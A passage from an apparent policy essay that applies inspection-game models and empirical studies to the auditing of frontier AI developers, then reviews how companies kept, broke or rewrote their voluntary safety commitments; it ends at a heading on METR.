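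Committing to the inspection schedule in advance prevents violations before the last inspection but not after it, and the schedule itself stays the same. In the case with two half-years, if neither side commits, the developer violates in the first half a third of the time. Overall, it gets away with a violation in 4/9 of games and is caught in 1/9. If the inspector commits to the one-in-three chance of inspecting in the first half, the developer complies until the inspection has been used. It then violates only if the inspection came in the first half, which happens in a third of games.

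Any fixed allowance of visits per developer has this weakness. A regulator can avoid it by drawing from the full list of developers every quarter. If it picks one of ten each time, a developer audited in January has the same 10% chance of an audit in April as the others. But for violations that an audit can find only in the quarter they happen, the 40% audit rate needed to deter them has to apply every quarter, which would take 16 audits a year instead of four.

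### What repetition adds

Persistent faults are easier to catch because each new audit is another chance to find them. In the example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, an audit of 8 out of 20 controls had a 32% chance of catching a given fault. The chance of missing it three years in a row is 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68, or about 31%, so three annual audits have about a 69% chance of catching it.

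That figure assumes a fresh random sample each year. If the auditor checked the same eight controls every time, three audits would catch only 40% of faults, because the auditor would never check the other 12 controls. If the auditor worked through all 20 before repeating any, the figure would be 83%. Rotation is therefore better for catching accidental faults. But a developer that wanted to break a rule would choose a control the auditor had just checked, so at least part of the sample should stay random.

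Even 69% after three years is slow for a serious fault, and short, frequent checks can do better. The filters on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off for about 11 months. If an auditor had tested one of ten routes to the models each week, chosen at random, it would have had a 34% chance of testing the contractor route within four weeks and a 99% chance within 11 months. These figures assume the contractor route was on the auditor's list. The checks wouldn't need to be secret, because an accidental fault stays in place whether or not the developer expects a check.

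### Evidence on predictable dates

A published inspection date gives a deliberate violator time to prepare. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes a yearly calendar showing when its part-time air monitors will run, which at many sites is one day in six. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data to compare the air around 1,193 of these sites on monitored and unmonitored days between 2001 and 2013.

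Pollution was 1.6% higher on the unmonitored days. The gap disappeared after a monitor was taken out of service, even though the calendar still showed when it would have run. There was also no gap around monitors that followed the same calendar but measured pollutants with no legal limit. The monitoring is therefore the most likely reason the air was cleaner every sixth day.

The average gap was only 1.6%, but it was more than 7% when a county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual standard. When pollution was far below the standard, Zou found no gap. Local governments, which face penalties if their county fails the standard, seem to have helped create the gap, because they were 10% more likely to issue a public pollution warning on a monitored day. An AI developer with an important release at stake is in a similar position to a county near its limit, and it can change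 a software setting far more easily than a city can clean its air.

More frequent monitoring mostly solved the problem. At sites monitored one day in three, the gap was under 0.3% and statistically insignificant, though Zou cautions that some of these sites still showed signs of gaming. Sites monitored daily showed none. Daily monitoring cost about $41,000 a year per site, roughly twice the $21,000 for monitoring one day in six. Automated checks on an AI developer's systems would probably also cost less per check if run more often, since most of the expense is in gaining access and setting them up.

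Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated a firm that reports a figure to an auditor over 12 rounds. If the firm knew the audit dates, it told the truth on those dates and exaggerated by five percentage points on the others. The auditor never caught it under any of five audit policies. One policy required auditing every later round after a suspicious gap, but the auditor never found one. When the auditor picked four rounds at random and kept them private, in all 30 runs it caught a firm that always exaggerated, after 1.3 rounds on average. It caught a firm that guessed at the dates after 2.1 rounds.

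These results follow almost directly from how Burnat and Davidson built the simulation. It has no payoffs and uses no data from real companies, so it can't show how often firms behave this way. A less obvious result is that a firm can hide the five-point exaggeration by reporting on 100 cases instead of 1,000, which widens the margin of error from about 3 points to about 10. Requiring a minimum sample helps prevent this, but auditing more often doesn't.

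A regulator can keep audit dates secret and still announce the audit rate, which deters developers only if they know it.

### Random dates, chosen targets

Secret dates don't help much if the auditor visits the wrong places. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate for one group of plants, assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly, and the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits officials had chosen themselves.

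The officials had been concentrating on the plants they suspected. Half of all plants got fewer than one inspection a year, while the plants officials expected to be dirtiest might get ten. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections chosen by officials reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones would have. They observed the weak effect of the extra visits directly, but this estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment, so it is less certain.

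A regulator can keep audit timing random and still focus on riskier developers by giving them more tickets in each draw. A developer with three tickets would be three times as likely to be picked as a developer with one, and nobody would know in advance when it would be picked. The regulator would need to publish its criteria for assigning tickets, such as the capability of a developer's models or the findings of its last audit. Otherwise, officials could assign extra tickets to punish a company they disliked. The regulator would also need decent information about each developer's risk. Duflo and colleagues found that even the Indian officials, who targeted plants so aggressively, knew little about how much each one polluted. An AI regulator would know less in its first years, so it should start with nearly equal tickets and adjust them as audit results come in.

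### When no auditor comes

A developer that doesn't know the dates may go a long time without an audit, and will wonder why. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, models what it might conclude. In the model, the firm doesn't know whether its inspector is constrained or functioning. A constrained inspector rarely manages an audit because it lacks staff or access. A functioning inspector chooses how hard to try, but even its best effort sometimes fails to produce an audit. The firm sees only whether an audit takes place and what it finds.

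In Lukyanov's numerical example, a constrained inspector audits in 2% of periods. A functioning inspector audits in 20% of periods with low effort and 80% with high effort. Given the example's gain, penalty and detection probability, an audit rate of 22% deters the firm. The firm initially thinks the two types of inspector are equally likely, so it expects an audit 41% of the time if it assumes a functioning inspector will make a high effort.

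Then a period passes with no audit. This happens 98% of the time with a constrained inspector but only 20% of the time with a functioning one at full effort. By Bayes' rule, the firm should now put the chance of a constrained inspector at 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.20), or 83%. Its expected audit rate falls to 15%, which is too low to deter a strategic firm that thinks only about the current period. A functioning inspector may still be auditing at 80% because it expects violations. But the firm can't see effort, and each further period without an audit makes it more confident that none will come. Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap.

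It is unclear how fast a real firm would fall into the trap. In the model, a detected violation ends the relationship, so the more a firm values future profits, the more it has to lose and the longer it may comply. Lukyanov shows only that a firm that values the next period's profit 90% as much as the current one's will violate after at most 575 periods without an audit. That limit is so high that it gives little indication of when the firm would violate.

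Two practical remedies are completing an audit and setting a reliable minimum audit rate. In the example, if the functioning inspector is making a high effort, one audit that finds nothing cuts the firm's estimate of the chance that the inspector is constrained from 83% to 11%. To see the effect of a higher minimum, suppose the constrained inspector's audit rate rose from 2% to 10% and the functioning inspector's best rate fell from 80% to 72%. The firm would still expect a 41% chance of an audit at the start, but after one missed audit it would expect 25%, which is enough to deter it. Lukyanov proves more generally that, for the same starting average, a higher minimum keeps the expected audit rate higher through any run of missed audits in which the functioning inspector tries its hardest.

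The European Union is the most exposed to this problem. Its AI Office has no inspection schedule, so a provider that hears nothing for two years may reasonably conclude that the Office lacks the staff to inspect it. Guaranteeing a small number of evaluations each year would prevent that. Illinois's annual cycle avoids the problem because a developer that missed an audit would be violating the law.

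### What should trigger an extra audit

Leading developers released new flagship models every few months in 2026. If a developer releases a model every quarter and has its audit each December, the January model will have been public for 11 months by then and obsolete for eight. The audit can still establish whether the developer followed its rules in January, but it comes too late to prevent harm from that model.

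Extra audits can begin when something happens instead of on a date. The table compares the main options.

| What starts the audit | What it is good at finding | How a developer could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| A yearly date | Any violation that leaves a record | Behave well as the date approaches |
| A random draw | Violations that leave no record | Delay the auditor at the door |
| A new model | Skipped or rushed tests before a release | Call the new model an update |
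| A large training run | Weak security around a model nobody has released | Stay just under the threshold |
| Heavy internal use | Risks from models that only staff can use | Understate the use |
| An incident | The cause of a known failure | Fail to report it |
| A whistleblower's report | What only insiders know | Find and punish the source |

Auditing every release would be expensive. A dozen developers with four releases each would need 48 audits a year, four times as many as under a yearly cycle, and there are few competent auditors. Von Stengel suggests that an inspection game could count "suspicious events" instead of periods. A regulator could treat each release as such an event and audit a random quarter of them, or 12 a year. If it told the developer only once the release file was complete, every release would have to be ready for an audit.

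A release trigger also misses what a company does with a model before selling it. Staff may use the model for months to write code or run experiments, with fewer safeguards than customers get. A training run above a set size is the earliest warning of such use, and it is fairly easy to define because computing power is measurable. Internal use is harder to define and almost invisible from outside. The quarterly summaries of internal risk that Illinois will require could help if they included a few plain numbers, such as how many AI agents act without human approval.

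Incidents are good evidence that something is wrong, but using them to trigger audits can discourage developers from reporting them. Suppose an extra audit costs a developer $3 million in staff time and delay, and a concealed incident has a 10% chance of being discovered. Reporting is then cheaper than concealment only if discovery would cost the developer more than $30 million. Illinois's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. A regulator can reduce the incentive to conceal by keeping audits that follow voluntary reports short and limited to the incident, and by auditing some developers that report nothing.

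Whistleblowers are the best source on violations that leave no record, because they can remember what was never logged. But if an auditor arrives a week after an employee complains, managers may work out who complained. Random audits make this harder. If the regulator runs four random audits for every one prompted by a tip, and doesn't give reasons for any of them, a manager who knows nothing else should estimate a one in five chance that a tip prompted the audit.

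## How internal norms change the audit rate

The audit rates calculated so far are based on the assumption that every developer complies only when it is in its interest. But real companies employ people who would refuse to skip a safety test even if no outsider could find out. These internal norms should let a regulator audit less often. How much less depends on how the norms are distributed across developers. If every developer is somewhat reluctant to break rules, the audit rate can fall steadily as that reluctance grows. But the rate may not be able to fall at all if some developers would never break a rule and the rest have no reluctance.

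### When every developer has some reluctance

Let g be the internal cost of a violation to the developer, expressed in money. It might include the cost of replacing engineers who resign in protest, the time managers spend overruling objections, and whatever the managers would pay to avoid a bad conscience. The developer bears this cost whether or not an audit finds the violation. The gain from violating is therefore b − g, and the deterring audit rate becomes:

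p* = (b − g) / (dS)

In the running example, skipping two weeks of tests is worth $20 million, an audit has a 50% chance of finding the violation, and the total sanction is $100 million. If g is $10 million, p* is 10/50, or 0.2, half the rate needed without the norm. At $2 million per audit, the regulator saves $400,000 per developer per year.

A dollar of internal cost deters more than a dollar of sanctions, because a violator bears the internal cost even if the violation goes undetected. To lower the audit rate to 0.2 through sanctions alone, the legislature would have to raise S by $100 million.

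Competition can outweigh a norm of this size. Suppose a rival is about to release a better model, and a two-week delay would cost the developer $60 million. With g still at $10 million, p* rises to 50/50 = 1, so the regulator would have to audit every year. The table shows p* for other combinations.

| Gain from violating (b) | No norm | g = $10 million | g = $25 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
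| $40 million | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| $60 million | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The $10 million norm halves the necessary audit rate in a quiet year but cuts it by only a sixth during a race. A regulator that reduced audits because a developer behaved well in quiet years would audit too little once a race began.

The norm also doesn't necessarily reduce violations. If the regulator doesn't announce an audit rate, one developer in ten still violates, because g, like S, doesn't appear in the formula for the violation rate. The developer complies without any audits only when g is larger than b. The regulator can prevent all violations by announcing an audit rate just above 0.2.

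To lower the audit rate safely, the regulator would need to know g, the developer's internal cost of a violation, which nobody outside the company can observe. Suppose the regulator believes g is at least $10 million and cuts the announced rate from 0.4 to 0.2, but g is really $5 million. A violation then costs the developer $5 million internally and $10 million in expected sanctions, less than the $20 million it gains, so it violates. If each violation does $40 million of harm and audits catch one in ten in time, the average harm per violation is still $36 million. The lower rate saves only $400,000, so the regulator would have to be almost 99% sure that g was at least $10 million to justify the risk.

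### When some developers would never violate

Suppose a share h of developers is committed, meaning they comply whatever the audit rate. The others are strategic and have no internal cost, and the regulator can't tell the two groups apart.

A strategic developer makes the same calculation as before, so deterring it still takes an audit rate of 0.4. The regulator's calculation hasn't changed either. Without an announced rate, it audits only if at least one developer in ten is violating. If half of all developers are committed, the strategic half must therefore violate one time in five to keep the overall rate at one in ten. In general, the share of strategic developers that violate is:

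q* / (1 − h) = 0.1 / (1 − h)

This share reaches 1 when h is 0.9. Above that level, fewer than one developer in ten violates even if every strategic one does, so an audit costs more than it returns on average. When h is 0.95, for example, an audit costs $2 million and returns an average of 0.05 × 0.5 × $40 million, or $1 million. The regulator therefore stops auditing, and every strategic developer violates.

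| Committed share (h) | Audit rate | Strategic developers that violate | All developers that violate | Average cost per developer per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 20% | 10% | $4 million |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 50% | 10% | $4 million |
| 0.95 | 0 | 100% | 5% | $2 million |

The last column adds the cost of audits to the harm they fail to prevent, again assuming $40 million of harm per violation. Raising the committed share from 50% to 80% changes neither the audit rate nor the number of violations. The remaining strategic developers violate more often, because any given developer is now less likely to be worth auditing.

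An audit rate has to deter the most tempted developer, so it depends on how reluctance to break the rules is spread among developers, as well as on how much there is overall. If all developers have a $10 million norm, the most tempted one has it too, and the rate can fall. If four-fifths of developers have an unshakeable norm and the rest have none, the regulator still has to deter a developer with no norm.

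This second model adapts the one in *The Tax Compliance Game* (Graetz, Reinganum and Wilde, 1986), which was built for the US tax authority, the IRS. The IRS commissioner at the time, Roscoe Egger, believed that the share of people who complied out of habit was falling, perhaps rapidly. In the model, taxpayers have either a high or a low income. "Habitual compliers" always report the truth, while strategic taxpayers with a high income may report a low income. The IRS sees each report and decides whether to audit it.

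A made-up example shows how closely the two models agree. Suppose half of all taxpayers have high incomes and owe $10,000 more than the rest, the fine for cheating is another $10,000, and an audit costs $2,000. If taxpayers care only about their average payoff, the IRS audits half of all low-income reports, unless habitual compliers make up more than 89% of taxpayers, in which case it audits none. When everyone is strategic, 11% of high earners cheat. When half are habitual compliers, 22% of the strategic high earners cheat, so the same number cheat overall. *An Equilibrium Model of Tax Compliance with a Bayesian Auditor* (Reinganum and Wilde, 1983), an earlier paper on the model, also found that the two effects exactly offset each other.

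In the tax game, an honest high earner reports a high income, which the IRS has no reason to audit. The IRS can't tell whether a report of low income is honest, because some people really do have low incomes. Careful and careless AI developers, by contrast, both report that they complied. This difference changes the formula for the audit rate but not the overall pattern.

Graetz and colleagues advise against basing policy on the result, and one of their reasons applies strongly to AI. If the IRS can't afford the audit rate that deters, every strategic taxpayer in the model cheats. Suppose there are ten developers but only enough competent auditors for three audits a year. The audit rate is then 0.3, which is too low to deter, so all the strategic developers violate. The overall violation rate becomes 1 − h, which is 50% when half of developers are committed and 20% when four-fifths are. When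 auditors are scarce, norms greatly affect how many violations occur, even though they still don't change the audit rate needed to deter. Graetz and colleagues think that every strategic taxpayer cheats in this case largely because the model allows only two income levels. When they let income vary over a range, a tight budget raised cheating less drastically.

Real auditors may not behave as the model predicts. Kim and Waller (2005), in *A Behavioral Accounting Study of Strategic Interaction in a Tax Compliance Game*, had people play a version of this game. In the model, the audit rate does not depend on the share of strategic taxpayers, but the participants playing auditors audited more often when that share was higher, and also when they were unsure of it. They wrongly believed that strategic taxpayers cheated more often when their share was higher. The taxpayers correctly expected the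 extra audits and cheated less.

The same habit could do harm when few developers are strategic. An official who thinks most AI developers are responsible may audit less for that reason alone. A strategic developer that understands the official's reasoning would then take more risks.

### When the regulator can commit to a rate

Graetz and colleagues exclude announced audit rates because they expect that once taxpayers have filed, the IRS will depart from any rate it announced. An AI regulator bound by statute, as in Illinois, lacks that freedom, so it can keep auditing even when the audits themselves are no longer worthwhile.

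Suppose the regulator commits to an audit rate just above 0.4. Strategic developers comply, and the audits cost about $800,000 per developer per year. Without audits, every strategic developer would violate, causing average harm of (1 − h) × $40 million. Auditing is therefore worth its cost as long as:

(1 − h) × $40 million > $0.8 million

This holds until h reaches 0.98. Between 0.9 and 0.98, a regulator that judges each audit by what it finds will stop auditing too early. When h is 0.95, stopping saves $800,000 per developer but allows $2 million of harm. A compromise rate of 0.2 would gain the regulator nothing, because every strategic developer would still be willing to violate.

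The threshold rises with the harm a violation causes. If the average violation did $1 billion of harm and the developer's gain stayed at $20 million, auditing would be worth its cost until h reached 0.9992. For violations that could contribute to a catastrophe, hardly any realistic level of trust would justify stopping audits.

### What h means for a dozen companies

The IRS could estimate how many taxpayers cheat by auditing a random sample of returns line by line, and it used the results to decide whom to audit in future. There are only about a dozen frontier AI developers, and what an auditor learns about one may not hold for another. For a single company, h is the regulator's estimate of the chance that the company is committed.

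An audit that finds nothing should raise that estimate, but often not by much. In the model by Lukyanov of a firm and an inspector of unknown capacity, the firm may also be committed or strategic. Let v be the chance that the firm is violating, taking both possibilities into account. After one clean audit, the estimate becomes:

new h = h / (1 − dv)

In the running example, without an announced rate, v is 0.1 and d is 0.5, so each clean audit multiplies h by about 1.05. A regulator that starts at 0.5 would need 12 clean audits to get above 0.9. At 0.4 audits a year, that would take 30 years on average, even if the company never changed its managers. A year without an audit doesn't change the estimate, because it provides no evidence about the company's conduct.

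If the announced audit rate deters everyone, v is 0 and clean audits are no evidence of commitment. A strategic developer complies because it fears the audit, and a committed one would comply anyway, so their records are identical. Clean audits are most informative where sanctions are too weak to deter. If a strategic developer would always violate, four clean audits would raise h from 0.5 to 0.94. A regulator with an effective audit regime therefore can't treat a run of clean reports as proof that the regime is unnecessary. It needs other evidence of commitment, such as how the company behaved when it had a strong reason to break a rule and thought nobody would notice.

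A developer can also have a good compliance record because it has had little opportunity or reason to break the rules. Graetz and colleagues suggest that many taxpayers who habitually comply may be wage earners with little opportunity to cheat. Similarly, an AI developer well ahead of its competitors has little to gain from skipping tests, so it may look committed until a competitor catches up.

They also describe people who comply only while they believe others do, but leave such people out of the model. Some developers may well be like this, because they lose customers as well as feel foolish when a rival takes a shortcut. If so, h could fall quickly across the industry after one company broke its rules and got away with it.

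### What a published commitment proves

A published safety framework is not strong evidence of good norms, because strategic companies have reasons to publish one even if they aren't careful. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a company that sells an AI system to a business customer. The company chooses how open to be to outside scrutiny and how much to do to reduce harm. The customer buys only if the company meets a minimum level of openness, such as providing a required set of documents, and then decides how closely to monitor the system.

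The company pays a penalty only if harm occurs and evidence of its responsibility emerges. Both its openness and the customer's monitoring make such evidence more likely to emerge. Once the company has met the customer's minimum, extra openness costs money, attracts no more customers and helps a regulator build a case. The company is therefore only as open as the customer requires.

A company does more to reduce harm when it is more likely to face a penalty. A customer who would find it hard to switch suppliers has little use for evidence of a fault, and so monitors the company less. Less evidence then emerges, which gives the company less reason to reduce harm. Burnat and Davidson call the result "proxy compliance", in which the company satisfies the visible requirement but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

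In the worked example, the chance of harm is 60% if the company does nothing, and society would be best off if the company eliminated the risk. The minimum level of openness is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Situation | Company's openness | Reduction in the chance of harm | Remaining chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switching supplier is very costly | 0.2 | 23 points | 37% |
| Switching is easier | 0.2 | 33 points | 27% |
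| Switching is easier and independent audits are strong | 0.2 | 60 points | 0% |

An outsider who looked only at openness would see no difference between these companies. Strong independent audits remove the remaining risk because the company can't limit the evidence they produce. In the example, even audits less than half as strong would have been enough, no matter how costly switching was.

The numbers are illustrative. Burnat and Davidson warn that an audit can become a formality too. The company in their example is purely strategic, so the example can't show how common proxy compliance is, but it does show that a strategic company may publish the same document as a committed one.

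How much publishing a framework raises h depends on how much more likely a committed company is to publish one than a strategic company. Suppose h starts at 0.5, and committed companies always publish a framework while strategic ones do so 90% of the time. Publication then raises h only to 0.53. In California, where the law requires large frontier developers to publish one, publication doesn't raise h at all. A promise that all committed companies but only 20% of strategic ones would make, such as letting an outside auditor read internal messages without notice, would raise h from 0.5 to 0.83.

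A commitment might still strengthen a norm, even though it can't prove that the norm exists. An engineer who objects to skipping a test has a better argument if the company has promised in writing to run it, and managers may find it more embarrassing to overrule the objection. That would raise g, but by an amount that the regulator can't determine from the document.

### Whether inspection weakens norms

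So far g and h have been independent of the audit rate. Some researchers worry that outside checks weaken norms, because people who would have behaved well out of conscience start to do only what the inspector requires.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with pairs of participants, an agent and a principal. The agent had 120 points and could give any number to the principal, who received double that amount. Before the agent decided, the principal could either require a minimum gift or leave the choice open. When the principal could require 10 points, agents gave an average of 23 if left free and 17.5 if the minimum was imposed. With a minimum of 5, the drop was larger, from about 25 points to 12. With a minimum of 20 there was almost no difference, because the requirement made up for most of the lost goodwill. Most agents who reacted badly said they saw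 the requirement as a sign of distrust.

Weak control therefore did the most damage, because it offended people without requiring much of them. An audit limited to querying a public model might also offend the people it audits while requiring little of them.

Later experiments found smaller effects. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with low and medium minimums four times, with a total of 476 participants. They largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these usually cancelled little of its benefit. In a further experiment, where 228 people received a flat fee whatever they chose, the hidden costs outweighed the benefits. People seem to object to control more when their answers don't affect their pay. A regulator should therefore be cautious about surveys in which AI staff predict that audits would make them care less about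 safety.

The other well-known evidence comes from Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), *A Fine is a Price*, which recorded how often parents collected their children late from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. In the fifth week, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $2.70, for arriving at least ten minutes late. Lateness at those six centres rose from an average of 8 cases per centre a week to about 16 while the fine was in force. The centres then dropped the fine, but lateness remained high, at about 19 cases a week, for the remaining four weeks. At the four centres that never had a fine, lateness drifted down from 10 cases a week to 8.

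People often cite this study as proof that a fine turns a moral duty into a purchase. Gneezy and Rustichini also offer another explanation, which is that the parents' contract didn't state the consequence of being late, so they may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. They could then have inferred from the small fine that nothing worse would follow. If that is right, the size of the penalty matters for AI too. A statute with a maximum first fine of $1 million could reassure a developer that had feared unlimited damage from a public scandal, even though that damage would remain possible.

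The study also provides limited evidence about inspection, because only the penalty changed. Teachers knew which parents were late both before and after the fine was introduced, so the chance of detection was always close to 100%. Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a very large fine would probably have stopped the lateness.

*Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, turned the day-care study into an online survey in which people predicted their own behaviour. In the initial results, fines reduced the lateness people expected of themselves and didn't change how they judged it morally, which contradicted the original study. Predictions about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than the arrival times of real parents. But the original result comes from only six centres that imposed a fine, so it would be unwise to base an audit regime on it.

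AI companies differ from both groups. Participants in the laboratory were offended by the distrust of a principal who had chosen to restrict them, but a yearly audit of every large developer doesn't imply distrust of any particular one. Within a company, the people with the strongest safety norms may also welcome an auditor who can take their concerns to the board. Audits seem most likely to cause resentment if an official picks out one company without explanation, or if auditors take up the safety team's time with trivial questions.

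The inspection game gives a limit to the damage. Suppose g starts at $10 million, and each increase of 0.1 in the audit rate wears away $1 million of it. At an audit rate of p, g is then $10 million − p × $10 million. The deterring rate rises from 0.2 to:

p* = (20 − 10) / (50 − 10) = 0.25

An audit rate of 0.4 would still deter the violation even if audits destroyed the norm completely, because the regulator calculated that rate for a developer with no norm. Erosion of the norm is therefore a danger mainly to a regulator that has already cut audits below that rate because it trusts the developer.

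Violations that audits can't find are the exception. If engineers could turn off a safeguard for an hour without leaving a trace, d would be close to zero and the engineers' own norms would be almost the only protection. An audit regime that improved record-keeping but made staff cynical could increase the violations it can't detect while reducing those it measures.

### Whether the threat of inspection strengthens self-regulation

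Outside oversight can also make private enforcement stricter. *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2005) studies industry bodies that police their own members, as stock exchanges have done with brokers. In the paper's model, the body decides how often to investigate members for cheating customers and how severely to punish them. It acts in the members' interest, so it investigates less often than customers would want. Lax enforcement gives members some monopoly power, even if they compete on everything else.

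The result changes when the government can carry out its own investigations. Members would rather have their own body investigate them, so the body becomes just strict enough to keep the government away. The government then makes no investigations, but the industry's enforcement stays strict because the government could investigate. Removing the government's power to inspect would bring back the lax enforcement, though an observer who saw good conduct and no inspections could easily think that power was unnecessary.

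An industry body that does just enough to keep government auditors away may still leave many violations. In the running example, a government that hasn't committed to an audit rate finds audits worthwhile only when more than one developer in ten is violating. The body could therefore tolerate violations by up to one in ten. If the government halved the cost of an audit to $1 million, the body would have to keep violations below one in twenty. Making government audits cheaper and better would thus improve self-regulation even if the government seldom used them.

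Frontier AI has no industry body with the power to investigate its members and punish them. Each developer runs its own controls, so a threat to inspect the whole industry would work poorly. A company that paid for strong controls could still face inspections because of a rival's misconduct, while a careless company would benefit from the others' restraint. Threatening each company separately avoids this. If a developer expects an audit to cost it $3 million in staff time and delay, cutting its audit rate from 0.4 a year to zero would save it $1.2 million a year on average. It would spend up to that amount on better controls if they reliably prevented audits.

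## Whether AI developers have kept their own commitments

Clean audits are weak evidence of a developer's norms when the audits deter violations, so promises that nobody can enforce are a better test. Frontier developers have been making such promises since 2023, and there is now a record of what they did when one became burdensome or awkward to keep.

### How to test a promise

To decide whether a company kept a promise, an outsider has to establish exactly what it promised, who could check, what happened, and whether the company changed the promise first.

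Whether a company has kept a commitment can depend on the exact wording. The pledges AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's best at the time, such as GPT-4, so they did not apply to a slightly weaker model. The version from that September covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best, which is a much broader commitment for a company whose models trail the industry's best.

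A lack of reported breaches is better evidence that a company kept a commitment when outsiders can check. Anyone can see whether a company published a document by a certain date, but only the company, or someone it lets in, can see which employees are able to copy a model's weights. A lack of reported breaches is therefore little evidence that the company restricts that access.

AI developers' commitments can be kept, broken, rewritten or impossible to judge, and much of the record falls into the last two groups. Rewritten commitments form a separate group because a company that relaxes a rule before doing what it forbade hasn't broken the rule. But the rule didn't restrain the company either, and that matters to a regulator deciding how often to audit.

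### The White House pledges

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House pledges in July 2023. Eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen companies in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025).

The team split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the pledges' own words. They then searched what each company had published up to the end of 2024, and gave a point only if a document showed that the company had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team settled disagreements. The two agreed on 363, or 76%, which is respectable but not high, since coin tosses would agree about half the time. The team blamed much of the disagreement on vague wording.

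The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. None of the other ten scored above 53%, and Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. The table shows how many companies had public evidence for some of the individual promises.

| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
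|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 16 |
| Report uses for which their models are unsuitable | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for every risk the pledge lists | 2 |
| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

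Companies did best on promises that took little effort or helped sales. Every developer wants to advertise what its models can do, and all sixteen earned the point for joining a forum just by belonging to a government consortium. Far fewer could show that they had told a government about risks or given a safety team real authority. Burnat and Davidson cite these scores as consistent with their model of proxy compliance.

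Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with eleven scoring zero. Some of those eleven hardly develop models, so the pledge did not suit them. Others may have had good reason to keep quiet, since detailed descriptions of security help thieves. But at least one company had published evidence for each of the three indicators, so the rest could probably have disclosed something. The best result, 92% for marking AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that made no such models automatically got full marks. The eight that did make them averaged 84%.

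A company could score zero on a pledge it had kept, because only one of the eight pledges, on public reporting, obliged companies to publish anything, and Wang and colleagues ignored leaks and press reports. A company could also earn a point without showing that its safeguard worked. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it a point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting abuse there.

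The scores also can't show that the pledges changed any company's behaviour. They mainly measure disclosure. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight less than 45%, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business already suited the pledges. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, perhaps six months after making a promise, what they did about it and what they would have done anyway.

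### From Seoul to the companies' own rules

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which were easier to test. Some had also signed the White House commitments, but the group added xAI and several companies from outside the United States. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Homewood and colleagues counted twelve companies with such a framework in May 2025, so at least four signatories were late three months after the deadline.

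In a more important Seoul promise, the signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in their frameworks. Each company sets the thresholds, measures its model against them, judges its own safeguards and can rewrite its framework.

Several developers have loosened their own commitments. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that lets it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The next month, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more capable models so that it no longer required protecting the weights from employees with access to the systems that process them. About a week later, Anthropic announced the first model under that standard. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, pointed out the sequence at the time.

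Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate, according to TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. The inspection game predicts that a developer with a moderate norm will behave this way in a race.

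Some revisions are reasonable, because developers wrote their first thresholds for models that nobody had built, and some of those thresholds were bound to be wrong. A revision is most suspicious when it relaxes a requirement shortly before that requirement would have taken effect, as Anthropic's change to its security standard did. Anthropic may have had an honest reason, such as finding the old standard impractical, but its earlier promise about insiders did not hold for the first model it was meant to cover.

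The same February revision also tightened Anthropic's commitments in one respect, by requiring regular public risk reports. Zvi was sceptical of these at first, but concluded after the August 2026 report that the company was revealing alarming things it did not have to disclose. Zvi added the condition that the company was not silently leaving out the worst, which no reader of the report can check.

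California's SB 53 has since made it illegal for a large developer to break its own published framework. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without the protections against misalignment that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high hacking ability. OpenAI denied this, saying that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the requirement applied only if the model could also act on its own over long periods.

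Both sides were arguing about a sentence OpenAI wrote. If developers can choose how to read their own rules after they know what a model can do, ambiguity is as useful to them as a late revision. An auditor could have asked OpenAI before the release what the sentence required and recorded its answer.

### METR at Anthropic

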